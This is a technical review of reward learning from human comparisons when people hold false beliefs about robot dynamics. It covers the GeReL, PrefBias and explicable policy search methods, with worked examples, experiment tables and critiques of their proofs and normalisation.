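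But people use rating scales differently. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose their own number of rating levels, they used anything from 4 to 12. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that comparisons reduce bias and inconsistency. GeReL treats a rating as a direct measure of probability, so if a strict person marks everything two points lower, the formula implies that she found every trajectory more surprising. Gong and Zhang normalised the ratings to even out such differences, but this also removes real differences in how surprised people were overall. In a comparison, a habit of marking low cancels out because it affects both options equally.

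GeReL also needs a separate distribution for every state and action. The small grid needs 196, and a drone with continuous speeds and positions would need infinitely many. Gong and Zhang's next method, PrefBias, has the same aim but uses comparisons.

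## PrefBias: separating wishes from false beliefs with comparisons

In the dissertation's third chapter, Gong returns to the campus delivery robot. This time it is good at avoiding pedestrians and can safely use a street crossing, but a user doubts this. She would rather it took the footbridge, a less crowded route that is longer and uses more energy. As with the covered paths, a robot that takes her answers at face value may use the bridge every time.

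PrefBias (preference-based reinforcement learning under a biased belief) is Gong's method for avoiding this mistake. Like GeReL, it infers a person's reward r_H and her belief T_H separately, but it also works with continuous states and actions. It then trains the robot on the reward alone. The robot learns to use the crossing, because the user would presumably want that if she knew how well the robot avoids people.

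PrefBias therefore corrects for the false belief, while explicable policy search (EPS) conforms to it as far as the task allows. This is the main difference between the two methods, which both learn from comparisons. If the observer of the windblown drone wants an efficient flight, PrefBias would have the drone fly the curve, while EPS would favour the zigzag. Gong intends PrefBias for settings where nobody watches the agent carry out the task, and accepts that its behaviour may look weird to an observer.

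### Adding belief to the choice model

Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers a segment is proportional to exp(R), where R is its summed reward. Gong multiplies this by the probability that the segment has in the person's own model of the world:

weight = P_H × exp(R)

P_H = ρ(s₀) × T_H(s₁|s₀, a₀) × T_H(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The chance that she prefers a segment is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

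Suppose one clip shows a robot crossing ice without slipping and another shows it crossing sand. The ice clip has a summed reward of 2 and the sand clip 1, because the ice is quicker. The person thinks the robot slips easily, so she gives the clean run over the ice a probability of only 0.1 and the run over the sand 0.6. The weights are then 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74, for the ice clip and 0.6 × exp(1), or 1.63, for the sand clip. She prefers the ice clip with a probability of 0.74 / (0.74 + 1.63), or 31 per cent, whereas a model based on reward alone predicts 73 per cent.

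A learner that uses reward alone can explain the 31 per cent only by giving the sand clip about 0.8 more reward than the ice clip, although the person's true reward is 1 lower for sand. It therefore learns the wrong order, and more answers from her will only make it more certain of it.

The log of the weight is R + log P_H, so belief and reward trade off against each other. A believed probability of 0.1 has the same effect as losing 2.3 points of reward. In continuous tasks, Gong assumes that the person's belief is a Gaussian density over next states. If the robot ends a step three standard deviations from where the person expected it, the log density is 4.5 lower than at the expected position. The robot loses 1 point per step in Gong's navigation tasks, so one such surprise would count as much as four or five wasted steps. Depending on how precise the person's expectations are, belief can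 easily outweigh reward in this formula.

### Two networks and a prior

The training procedure extends that of Christiano and colleagues.

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program uses the results to train a network that predicts the next state. This network is its estimate of the true dynamics T_A.
2. The program selects pairs of segments, and a person says which one she prefers in each pair.
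3. The program adjusts a reward network and a belief network in turn, so that together they fit the answers.
4. After a set number of comparisons, soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the policy on the learned reward, and the cycle starts again.

The belief network helps interpret the answers but is not used in the fourth step, where the policy learns from what actually happens to the robot.

The reward and belief networks are Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network has a single number for the strength of each connection, while a Bayesian one has a mean and a standard deviation, so it can represent uncertainty. The reward network outputs a number for each state and action. The belief network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the next state that the person expects. Training minimises

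KL(reward network‖its prior) + KL(belief network‖its prior) − average log-probability of the answers

The two KL terms keep the networks close to their starting assumptions unless the answers move them away. These assumptions matter a lot because each answer depends only on the sum of reward and log-probability, so many combinations of the two can fit the same answers.

Gong has no information about the reward in advance, so the reward's prior has random means. For the belief, Gong uses the parameters of the dynamics network as the prior means. This assumes that the person is roughly right about how the robot moves, with some deviations from the truth. On a navigation task, this prior led to a more accurate belief and reward, and a better policy, than a random prior did.

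That test suited the copied prior fairly well, because the false beliefs in the navigation tasks concern particular places, such as ice or the edge of a pit, and the true dynamics are a good guess everywhere else. They would be a much worse guess for someone who thinks the controls are reversed, as the simulated observer did in the GeReL grid experiment. Gong suggests using crowdsourcing to learn a prior that captures common misconceptions.

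Gong also introduced a rule for choosing which segments to show. For each candidate pair, the program predicts the person's answer twice, once with the estimated true dynamics and once with her estimated belief. It then picks the pairs with the largest KL divergence between the two predictions. If the true dynamics made the ice and sand clips equally likely, the predictions for that pair would be 73 and 31 per cent, with a divergence of 0.37. A pair with both predictions at 73 per cent would score zero, because her answer could not help tell the false belief from the truth.

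The rule did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random, by prediction uncertainty, or by disagreement among several predictors. Gong's explanation is that the rule finds pairs that are informative about the belief but neglects the reward. The prior may be another reason, because at the start of training the belief network is close to a copy of the dynamics network, so the two predictions hardly differ and the rule has little basis for choosing pairs.

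### Five tasks with false beliefs

Gong compared PrefBias with PEBBLE, a leading method for learning from comparisons. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed PEBBLE to need fewer comparisons than the procedure of Christiano and colleagues. The agent first explores without feedback and gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It learns with SAC, and the program recalculates the reward of all stored experience whenever the reward network changes.

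Given 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. The older procedure performed worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with more feedback. But in these tests a program answered the comparisons, always choosing the segment with more true reward. PEBBLE uses the reward-only choice model, so it cannot represent a false belief.

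In Gong's experiments, a synthetic human answered according to the true task reward and a false belief that Gong had written. The reference was again SAC trained on the true reward, which neither PrefBias nor PEBBLE had access to.

| Task | True dynamics | Synthetic human's belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1: an icy and a sandy corridor | The robot copes with ice but may get stuck in sand | The robot moves erratically on ice and copes with sand, if sometimes slowly | PrefBias matched SAC; PEBBLE fell short |
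| Navigation 2: a pit near the direct route | The robot can move safely beside the pit | The robot may fall in when it gets close | PrefBias matched SAC; PEBBLE fell short |
| Lunar Lander: landing a spacecraft between two flags | An invisible wind pushes the craft to the right | There is no wind | Neither matched SAC |
| Hopper: a one-legged robot | Random noise disturbs some movements | The robot moves reliably | PrefBias did much better than PEBBLE, with high variance |
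| Cheetah: a running robot | Random noise disturbs some movements | The robot moves reliably | PrefBias came closer to SAC than PEBBLE did |

PrefBias needed 800 comparisons to match SAC on the navigation tasks. A program can easily provide that many, but it is a lot to ask of a person. PrefBias also took more training steps than PEBBLE because it fits two networks.

The routes in the navigation tasks are the clearest evidence that the false belief caused PEBBLE's trouble. In the corridor task, PEBBLE's score first rose to SAC's level and then fell. Gong attributes this to the agent finding the icy corridor while exploring, then learning a reward that penalised ice and switching to the sand. In the pit task, PEBBLE took a detour to stay away from the pit. PrefBias used the icy corridor in the first task and the short cut in the second.

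The other three tasks are harder to interpret. Gong does not explain why both methods fell short on Lunar Lander, and the chapter's conclusion that PrefBias reaches "near-oracle performance" fits only the navigation tasks. On Hopper, PEBBLE's score stayed close to zero after some early attempts. The choice formula may partly explain this. A synthetic human who thinks the robot moves reliably will give a very low probability to any step that noise has disturbed. Her answers may then depend more on which segment had less noise than on which showed better hopping, and PEBBLE would have little to learn from. A real person might not notice such small disturbances, so the gap on Hopper could be much smaller with real feedback.

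The experiments also lack two useful controls. Gong did not report how PEBBLE performs on these tasks when the synthetic human's belief is correct, or how PrefBias performs with its belief fixed at the true dynamics. Without these controls, it is hard to say how much of each gap between PEBBLE and PrefBias comes from the false belief and how much from other differences between them. Gong and Zhang had included the second kind of control when they tested GeReL.

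### Real people may choose differently

An experimenter knows a synthetic human's true reward and belief, and so can check what the method inferred. But Gong's synthetic humans used the same kind of model that PrefBias assumes. The experiments show that PrefBias can undo a distortion whose form is known in advance. They don't show whether people's answers have that form.

There is some reason to doubt this, because Gong's formula counts a low believed probability against a segment whether the surprise is good or bad. Someone who expects the robot to slip on the ice would mark it down for crossing safely. That makes sense if she is choosing the clip she expected, but it is less plausible if she is choosing the one she prefers, since people often like good surprises. Gong justifies the formula by arguing that preferences reflect the policy a person thinks the agent should follow, but that does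 not imply that she dislikes every unlikely outcome.

Other researchers model how beliefs affect the value people place on an agent's actions. In the model of Dandekar and colleagues, a person judges each action by how well she thinks things will go afterwards, given how capable she takes the agent to be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge a segment by its total reward and by how promising the robot's position is at the end. In one of its examples, two people want a robot to reach the same place, but only one believes that it can move through walls, so they value the same positions very differently. The paper shows that a learner can recover a reward that fits a person's goal even when her choices rest on false beliefs.

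These models and Gong's could give different predictions for the ice clip. Under Gong's formula, a believed probability of 0.1 cuts the clip's weight to a tenth, however bad a slip would have been. But if people judge actions by their expected results, they should mind the icy route very little if a slip delays the robot by a second, and a great deal if it ends in a pit. An experiment could test this by keeping the chance of slipping fixed and varying how bad a slip would be. If this changed people's answers, PrefBias would misread some of them even with a perfect estimate of the person's belief.

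The trial by Shaheen and colleagues supports the premise that beliefs about slipping change people's comparisons, but it can't be used to choose between the formulas, because the participants never saw the elf move and so had no surprising outcomes to judge. The instructions also shifted participants' feedback by 0.5 standard deviations with pictures of grass and 0.7 with pictures of ice, on top of the effect that ran through their stated beliefs, which suggests that belief isn't the only cause. The researchers measured belief with a single rating on a five-point scale, which may have missed some of its effect. But a warning about slippery ground may also make people more cautious in general, and Gong's synthetic humans don't include this caution.

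The synthetic humans also do not learn. A real person's belief about ice would probably change over 800 comparisons, but PrefBias fits one belief to all their answers.

Because people are willing to learn, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them typical, unfiltered clips of the agent's current behaviour before asking for comparisons, so that there is less of a false belief to cancel. In their simulation, the trained policy's average return fell from 7.92 to 3.49 when a simulated judge made the fairly small mistake of assuming that the agent would act at random one time in ten. For the delivery robot, showing the user a few videos of it using the crossing might help as much as a second neural network, provided that she believes them.

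## Explicable policy search: one learned reward for what people expect

PrefBias infers a person's reward and her belief separately, which requires two networks and a good prior. An agent that only has to behave as its observer expects does not need to separate the two. If the observer does not expect a robot to cross the ice, the robot can take that into account without finding out whether she thinks it would slip or dislikes seeing it there.

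Explicable policy search (EPS) takes this shortcut by training a single surrogate reward, u_H, which scores how expected each step is. Gong and Zhang consider it possible but impractical to learn the belief and the reward separately in real tasks. The 2021 workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, had already called separate learning "largely inefficient and unnecessary".

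### Task reward and explicability score

The agent searches for the policy that maximises

expected task reward − λ × KL(p_A‖p_H)

The task reward is the discounted sum of the engineered reward r_A. p_A gives the probability of each trajectory when the agent follows its policy under the true dynamics, and p_H gives the probability the observer would assign to it. The explicability score is minus the KL divergence, so it is at most zero. The reconciliation weight λ sets how much task reward the agent will give up for a better score. Gong keeps r_A in the objective partly because the designer may know things about the agent's abilities that the observer overlooks, and partly because doing so speeds up learning.

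Gong and Zhang also considered a simpler score, the average of p_H over the agent's trajectories. Suppose the observer expects a drone to pass a tower on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. A drone that always goes left scores 0.7, while one that goes left and right with those probabilities scores 0.58. The KL divergence, where lower is better, reverses the ranking, with 0.36 for the first drone and zero for the second. Gong and Zhang prefer the KL divergence because they think a trajectory should occur exactly as often as the observer expects.

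They are not obviously right. A viewer can't tell these drones apart after one flight, and after twenty may well find the drone that always goes left easier to understand.

The score also ignores how similar two paths are, which was the basis of the distance methods in classical planning. Two paths that the observer considers equally probable count equally, even if one runs a metre from the path she had in mind and the other a kilometre. The zigzag in Gong and Zhang's drone example therefore scores well only if she gives some probability to paths near the straight line. Gong and Zhang regard similarity as an equally important aspect of explicability and leave it to future work.

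### From two hidden models to one reward

Both p_A and p_H are products of probabilities, so their logarithms are sums. The starting state has the same probability in both and cancels out, which leaves

score = average over the agent's trajectories of the sum over steps of [log T_H + log π_H − log T_A − log π]

The agent can estimate T_A from experience and knows its own policy π. It knows neither the observer's belief T_H nor her expected policy π_H, but these two appear only as a sum. Gong and Zhang call this sum the surrogate reward:

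u_H = log T_H(s′|s, a) + log π_H(a|s)

u_H is the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to a step. If she gives the drone a 0.8 probability of steering straight and then a 0.95 probability of holding its line, the step has a probability of 0.76 and a u_H of −0.27. A step to which she gives a 1 per cent chance has a u_H of −4.6.

The two remaining terms are entropies. Averaged over what the agent does, −log π is the entropy of its policy. Averaged over what then happens, −log T_A is the entropy of the true dynamics, which Gong and Zhang call environment entropy. The agent's reward for each step becomes

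r_A + λ × (u_H + environment entropy + policy entropy)

The program only approximates the KL divergence, which weights every step equally. The program discounts u_H and the entropies along with r_A, so a surprise late in a long run counts for less than one at the start.

The program uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues to learn u_H from comparisons, but replaces each segment's summed reward with its summed u_H. Because u_H is a log-probability, the observer's chance of picking a segment is proportional to the probability she gives it. If she gives one segment a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.2, she picks the first with a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent.

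### The training loop

Gong and Zhang's supplement describes the algorithm, which is similar to the one for learning from preferences but adds a model of the dynamics.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores every step.
2. The program trains a network on the stored steps to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and serves as the estimate of T_A.
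3. The program selects pairs of segments for which its prediction of the person's answer is most uncertain, and she says which segment in each pair is more expected.
4. The program fits the u_H network to her answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss. It clips the network's output to a fixed range and normalises it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until she has judged a set number of pairs.
5. The program recalculates u_H for all stored steps, as PEBBLE does with its learned reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC) then updates the policy on the combined reward, and the cycle starts again.

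Clipping also puts a lower limit on u_H, so even the most unexpected step has a finite penalty. Without that limit, a step the observer thought impossible would make the KL divergence infinite, and no amount of task reward could make up for it.

Two details of the published description are unclear. SAC already rewards policy entropy, weighted by a parameter called the temperature, which must equal λ to match the EPS objective. Gong and Zhang took most of SAC's settings from an existing implementation and do not say whether they changed this one. They also say they train the dynamics network on squared prediction error, which fits the mean of its Gaussian but not the spread. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its spread, so their estimates of environment entropy may be poor if they used no other loss.

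### What the reconciliation weight does

The effect of λ is easiest to see when the agent makes one choice and the observer is right about the dynamics. The explicability score is then just −KL(π‖π_H), and setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best policy:

π(a) ∝ π_H(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

The agent starts from the observer's odds and shifts them towards actions with more reward. Suppose the observer gives action A a probability of 0.9 and action B 0.1, but A earns 5 points and B earns 8. Only the 3-point difference in reward matters, so the agent's odds of A against B are 0.9 to 0.1 × exp(3/λ).

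| λ | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 to 40.3 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 2.01 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.9 to 0.27 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.9 to 0.13 | 87% |

The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 1.37, where λ × log 9 equals the 3-point difference in reward between them. The probability of A never exceeds 90 per cent, however large λ becomes, because the agent copies the observer's uncertainty as well as the action she considers most likely. The table also depends on the units of reward, so if the designer multiplied every reward by ten, λ would have to be ten times larger to produce the same behaviour.

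In a longer task the same formula applies at every step, except that r(a) also has to include the value of everything that follows.

Gong and Zhang set λ by hand for each task. In their navigation tasks they tried values from 0 to 3, and paths moved from SAC's route towards the observer's as λ increased. Gong suggests letting λ vary from state to state, since the observer may be wrong about only part of the environment.

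A fixed λ does not protect against bad outcomes. Suppose a robot has two routes, and the observer thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that it will take the first. On that route, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a pit, where it loses 100 points. The observer knows this but doesn't much care whether the robot falls in. The expected loss is 10 points, but with λ at 2.5, matching her expectation gives that route an advantage of 2.5 × log 99, or 11.5 points. The robot therefore takes the risky route 64 per cent of the time. The designer can raise the penalty or lower λ, but has to guess by how much, so the later safe version of EPS replaces λ with explicit limits.

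### Places where the observer is wrong

If the observer misjudges what an action will do, the action carries an extra penalty, however much she expected the agent to take it. The best policy for a single choice becomes

π(a) ∝ π_H(a) × exp(r(a)/λ − KL(T_A‖T_H))

where the KL divergence compares the true and believed outcomes of action a. Suppose that action B in the table has two outcomes, each with a true probability of 0.5, while the observer believes that their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51, which multiplies the odds of B by 0.6. With λ at 3, the probability of A rises from 77 to 85 per cent.

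These penalties add up over a long trajectory, so a drone can score better by doing one very surprising thing to avoid several smaller surprises. The windblown drone holds its line with a probability of 0.2 each second, while its observer assumes 0.95, so every second of straight steering in the wind lowers the explicability score by 1.9. Suppose there is a sheltered side street where she is right about the dynamics. She gives the turn into it a probability of only 1 per cent, but once the drone is there she expects it to follow the street. The turn therefore lowers the score by 4.6, but only once. If the street saves the drone three seconds of wind, which would lower the score by 5.7, taking it is the more explicable choice.

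Gong and Zhang note this incentive and compare their problem with learning in one environment for use in another. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent in a source environment, such as a simulator, to perform well in a target environment with different dynamics. They also minimise a KL divergence between two distributions of trajectories, and arrive at the ordinary reward plus policy entropy plus a correction:

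log T_target(s′|s, a) − log T_source(s′|s, a)

The correction is zero for a transition that is equally likely in both environments, and negative for one that is likely in the source but unlikely in the target. In one example, the target environment has a wall across the middle and the source does not. The correction penalises the agent in the source for walking through the place where the wall would be, so the agent learns to go round it.

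In EPS, the real world is the source and the observer's imagined world is the target. The mathematics is nearly the same as in the work of Eysenbach and colleagues, who collect a small number of transitions from the target environment and train classifiers to tell them from source transitions, which gives the correction directly. EPS cannot collect transitions from an imagined world, so it has to rely on the observer's comparisons.

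### What environment entropy does

Taken alone, environment entropy rewards an agent for being somewhere unpredictable. It would send a drone into gusts, or a robot onto the most slippery part of the floor. Gong and Zhang defend this preference by arguing that the agent's choice of action matters less in noisy places, so its trajectory is more likely to match what the observer expects even if its policy doesn't.

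The full objective doesn't support this explanation. Averaged over the true outcomes, log T_H plus the environment entropy equals −KL(T_A‖T_H), which is never above zero. If an action has two equally likely outcomes and the observer knows this, the average of log T_H is −0.69 and the entropy is 0.69, so the total is zero. The total is also zero for a completely predictable action that she understands. The entropy bonus only cancels the penalty that log T_H imposes on noise, so the agent has no reason to prefer either place.

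Their argument also fits poorly with their assumption that the observer can see actions as well as states. If she can, an unexpected action lowers the score by the same amount in a noisy place as in a quiet one. The argument makes more sense for an observer who sees where a drone goes but not what its rotors do. Gong and Zhang say that for such an observer the score should compare only what she can see, but they do not derive this version.

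The bonus cancels fully only if u_H is exactly the right size. If u_H is too small, part of the bonus remains and the agent seeks out noise.

### Is the surrogate reward unique and sufficient?

Gong and Zhang claim that u_H contains all the information about the observer that the policy search needs, and no more. In Proposition 1, they state that exactly one u_H makes the choice model reproduce the observer's expected distribution of trajectories. In the proof, they set the sum of u_H over a trajectory equal to the sum of log T_H + log π_H over the same trajectory, plus a constant C. For a one-step trajectory, u_H must therefore equal log T_H + log π_H + C. The sum over a ten-step trajectory would then include C ten times, but the equation includes it only once, so C must be zero.

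There are several gaps between this proof and the algorithm. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique u_H would require optimising over all pairs of trajectories, which is not feasible. The rest of this analysis goes beyond what they discuss.

The most basic problem is that log T_H depends on the next state, while the u_H network takes only the current state and action as input. In the earlier example, the action's two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and believed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so log T_H is −0.11 for the first and −2.30 for the second. A function of state and action must assign both outcomes the same value, so it cannot reproduce the observer's distribution, and the proposition fails as stated.

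The policy search can work without the separate values. The agent chooses an action before the outcome occurs, so it needs only the average of log T_H under the true dynamics, which is −1.20. Adding the environment entropy of 0.69 gives −0.51, the negative of the KL divergence. A u_H that stored only the average log T_H would therefore be sufficient, but it would depend on the true dynamics as well as the observer's beliefs. If the wind changed, the correct average would change even if her beliefs did not.

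But comparisons don't generally teach the network this average, and the penalty it learns depends partly on which pairs the program shows. Suppose the program always compares the action with a segment that the observer considers certain. Under the choice model, she picks the action 47 per cent of the time after the outcome she thinks likely and 9 per cent after the other, or 28 per cent overall. A single number that predicts 28 per cent is −0.93. If the program always compares the action with a segment to which she gives a 5 per cent chance, the best number is −1.56. After adding the entropy, the penalty for her false belief is 0.24 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, although the correct penalty is 0.51 in both.

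Giving the network the next state as well would help, and it is a fairly simple change. The correction of Eysenbach and colleagues already depends on the next state. The problem also disappears if every action has only one possible outcome, because the state and action then determine the next state.

### A constant for every step

The proof removes the constant C by comparing trajectories of different lengths. But if the two segments in every pair have the same length, a constant added to every step cancels out of the predicted answers, so the data cannot determine it.

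Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that this can matter a great deal. The constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it adds the same amount to each. But if an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, the constant can change which episode length is best. In their example, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points per step turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. They found that, without a workaround, learning from summed rewards performed "catastrophically poorly" in such tasks with both synthetic and human preferences. They suggest that this may be one reason researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

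Gong and Zhang's navigation tasks end at a goal, and the robot loses 1 point per step. With λ at 2.5, a constant error of 0.4 in u_H is enough to cancel this penalty. The robot also receives 100 points for arriving and extra reward for moving towards the goal, which probably explains why it did reach the goal in their experiments. A task without such strong incentives would be more vulnerable to this error.

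Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a result that partly supports the proposition. Infinitely many comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if people compare segments of different lengths, including single steps with empty segments, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If people compare only complete runs from the start, a learner could move reward from one step to another without changing the answers it predicts, although this would not change the best policy in the same environment.

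Comparing segments of different lengths would put long segments at a disadvantage, because a long segment has a low probability even if every step looks normal. Twenty steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.12, while two steps with a probability of 0.5 each have 0.25. Under the choice model, the observer would call the short, erratic segment more expected about two times in three. A real person would probably judge how normal each segment looks and ignore its length. GeReL avoided this by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-step segment, but EPS has no such correction.

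There may be a way to fix the constant without comparing different lengths. In any state, the observer's probabilities for all combinations of action and next state must add up to 1. Suppose a state has two actions with one outcome each, and their learned values are 2.2 and 0. The exponentials of these values add up to 10.0, so subtracting log 10.0, or 2.3, from both values gives −0.1 and −2.3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The program could impose this condition during training, at least in small tasks. Gong and Zhang normalise the rewards instead.

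### Normalising away the strength of an expectation

Normalising the learned reward is common in this field. For example, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a paper on learning to play video games, treats the scale of the reward as arbitrary and repeatedly resets it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen by trial and error. In that paper, the learned reward stands for what the agent should achieve, and multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy earns the most.

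The scale of u_H matters in EPS because the program adds u_H to two entropies, and the sum equals the explicability score only if u_H is a true log-probability. For example, if the agent makes a single choice between two actions, a program might rescale their u_H values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaled values are then 1 and −1 whether the observer is almost certain (probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001) or leans only slightly towards one action (0.55 and 0.45). If the task rewards are equal, the agent picks the more expected action 88 per cent of the time in both cases. In a larger task the program rescales all states together, which preserves how strong the observer's expectations are in one state relative to another but still loses their overall strength.

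Adjusting λ does not repair this, because λ multiplies both u_H and the entropies. It can restore the balance between u_H and the task reward, but not between u_H and the entropies. For example, suppose normalising shrinks u_H to a tenth of its size. Where outcomes are a coin flip and the observer knows it, log T_H now contributes −0.07 while the entropy still contributes 0.69. With λ at 2.5, the agent gains about 1.6 points per step there, more than the 1-point penalty for each step in the navigation tasks. Gong and Zhang do not report the mean or spread to which they normalise, so it is hard to tell how large this effect was in their experiments. We also can't tell from their values of λ how many points of task reward the agent gives up for one unit of explicability.

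With continuous states, the choice of units can change the reward. Measuring a drone's position in centimetres instead of metres raises the position's entropy by log 100, or 4.6, per coordinate. In the exact score, log T_H falls by the same amount, which cancels the increase. After normalising, u_H stays the same, so the change of units adds 4.6λ per coordinate to the reward at every step.

There is still reason to distrust the raw scale, because comparisons reveal it only through people's inconsistency. Under the model, an observer who gives two segments probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the first 60 per cent of the time. If she always picks the likelier segment instead, her answers reveal only which segment she finds likelier. Skalse and colleagues show that such consistent answers contain less information about the reward than noisy ones that follow the formula. A network trained on them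 will keep increasing the gap in reward between the two segments until clipping stops it. The raw scale would then reflect how carefully she answers more than how strongly she expects one behaviour.

### Limits that Gong and Zhang state

Gong and Zhang assume a fixed belief, noisy rationality and the summed choice model. They also assume that the observer only watches. The method does not cover cases where the observer works alongside the robot and each has to respond to what the other does.

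They also concede that EPS will sometimes override what the user wants, since the engineered reward can outweigh her expectations. They consider this necessary and argue for keeping the engineered reward even if the agent could estimate the user's own reward perfectly, because she may misunderstand the task. But they add that a deployed system would need to explain to users why it ignored their preferences. Those explanations would bring back some of the communication that EPS was meant to make unnecessary, and users would need them when the agent's behaviour is most surprising.

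## Explicable policy search tested in navigation and driving

Gong and Zhang tested EPS on four simulated navigation tasks and in a driving simulator. In the navigation tasks, a synthetic human with a known false belief answered the comparisons. In the driving study, one group of people answered the comparisons and another rated the trained agents. The workshop version, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, had already described experiments of both kinds, so the two papers should probably count as one body of evidence.

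### Pits, ice and sand

Each navigation task takes place in a square area seven units wide. The robot starts in the upper left corner and chooses a speed and direction for each move, and random noise then slightly alters the move. The robot gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for entering a pit.

| Task | Layout | True dynamics | Synthetic human's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A pit near the shortest route to a goal in the upper right corner | The same everywhere | The robot is more likely to fall in when it is close to the pit |
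| D2 | As D1, but the pit is one unit lower, so the robot can pass it on either side | The same everywhere | As in D1 |
| D3 | A goal in the lower right corner, with an icy road along the top (and a pit at its far end) and a sandy road down the left | The robot copes well with ice but easily gets stuck in sand | The robot slips on ice, may fall into a nearby pit and copes well with sand |
| D4 | As D3 | The robot copes with both but is slower on sand | As in D3 |

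These beliefs resemble the ones Gong used to test PrefBias, where the right response was to ignore them, but an EPS agent should conform to them when doing so sacrifices little reward. Gong and Zhang changed only the synthetic human's belief and left her reward equal to the engineered one. They argue that this makes no difference because u_H can encode both belief and reward. That may be so, but the experiments never included an observer who wanted something different from the designer.

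They compared EPS with three other methods. The first is soft actor-critic (SAC), trained on the engineered reward alone. The second, comparison-only learning, ignores that reward and uses the procedure of Christiano and colleagues to learn from answers about which segment is more expected. The third, policy shaping, trains one policy in each of these two ways and multiplies their action probabilities. The table gives the average return over 100 runs of each trained agent, with standard deviations in brackets.

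| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | 95.53 (1.88) | 94.07 (2.43) | 96.80 (1.16) | 92.37 (1.80) |
| SAC | 97.46 (1.53) | 95.65 (1.98) | 94.47 (2.77) | 93.27 (2.03) |
| Comparison-only | 74.51 (29.92) | 23.28 (43.71) | −50.76 (56.49) | 26.52 (49.02) |
| Policy shaping | 93.91 (3.55) | 95.55 (3.17) | −178.76 (63.88) | 90.11 (14.79) |

In D1 and D2, SAC took the shortest path and EPS made a detour round the pit, which lowered its return by 1.9 and 1.6 points. In D4, SAC took the icy road and EPS took the sandy one, which lowered its return by 0.9 points. So in these three tasks, behaving more as the observer expected reduced the agent's return by at most 2 per cent.

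The differences between EPS and SAC are small enough that luck in training could account for some of them. The standard deviations measure how much one trained agent varies from run to run, not how much the result would change if Gong and Zhang trained the agent again. The D3 result is a reason for caution because EPS earned 2.3 points more than SAC, even though SAC maximised only the return and its entropy bonus. Gong and Zhang also write that EPS came second to the best method in every task, but it came second only in D1 and D4, first in D3 and third in D2.

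Comparison-only learning did badly in every test. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the difficulty of telling which steps deserve credit when the main reward comes at the end. Their pictures of the learned u_H show a lot of uncertainty, and they conclude that u_H is a poor guide on its own but a useful addition to the engineered reward. The low returns are weak evidence for EPS, though, because they are measured with a reward that the comparison-only agent had no access to.

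The supplement reports a more useful control, in which the synthetic human had correct beliefs. EPS took the same routes as SAC and earned about the same reward, and Gong and Zhang think it may have learned slightly faster. This makes it unlikely that EPS simply takes detours whatever the observer believes.

Gong and Zhang also did not test, as a control, an agent that adds λ × u_H to the engineered reward and leaves out environment entropy. They say that SAC and comparison-only learning could not use both sources of reward because the formats differ, but once a network has turned the comparisons into u_H, both are numbers for each step and can be added. The results therefore don't show whether the environment entropy term helped, hurt or had no effect.

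### When EPS overrides the observer

D3 and D4 differ only in the sand itself. The synthetic human has the same belief in both and expects the robot to take the sandy road. EPS took the icy road in D3, against her expectation, and the sandy road in D4.

The formula for a single choice gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that the observer gives the sandy road a probability of 0.9 and that λ is 2.5. An EPS agent then takes the sand more often than not, as long as it loses less than 2.5 × log 9, or 5.5 points, by doing so. In D4 it loses about 1 point, so it takes the sand 86 per cent of the time. In D3 it could easily lose 100 points by getting stuck, so it would practically never take the sand.

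Gong and Zhang chose each λ to bring out differences from the other methods, and report only that the values lay between 2.0 and 2.8. A lower λ in D3 is unlikely to have produced the contrast, because across that range the threshold in the example moves only from 4.4 to 6.2 points, and the two roads differ by far more than that in D3 and far less in D4. But two kinds of sand are not enough to locate the switch, and Gong and Zhang did not test a road with a penalty of 5 or 10 points. Hanni and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later complained that λ needs careful tuning by trial and error because reward and entropy are on different scales.

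The contrast also depends on the engineered reward. The agent avoided the sand in D3 because being stuck lost it points at every step and kept it from the 100 points at the goal. If a designer forgot to penalise something that the observer also overlooked, nothing in the objective would make EPS avoid it.

### Why multiplying two policies can fail

Policy shaping did well in three tasks but very badly in D3, where it lost 179 points on average. Gong and Zhang explain this with a choice between two actions. If one policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both products are 0.09, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling. Two confident policies that disagree can therefore combine into one that chooses at random.

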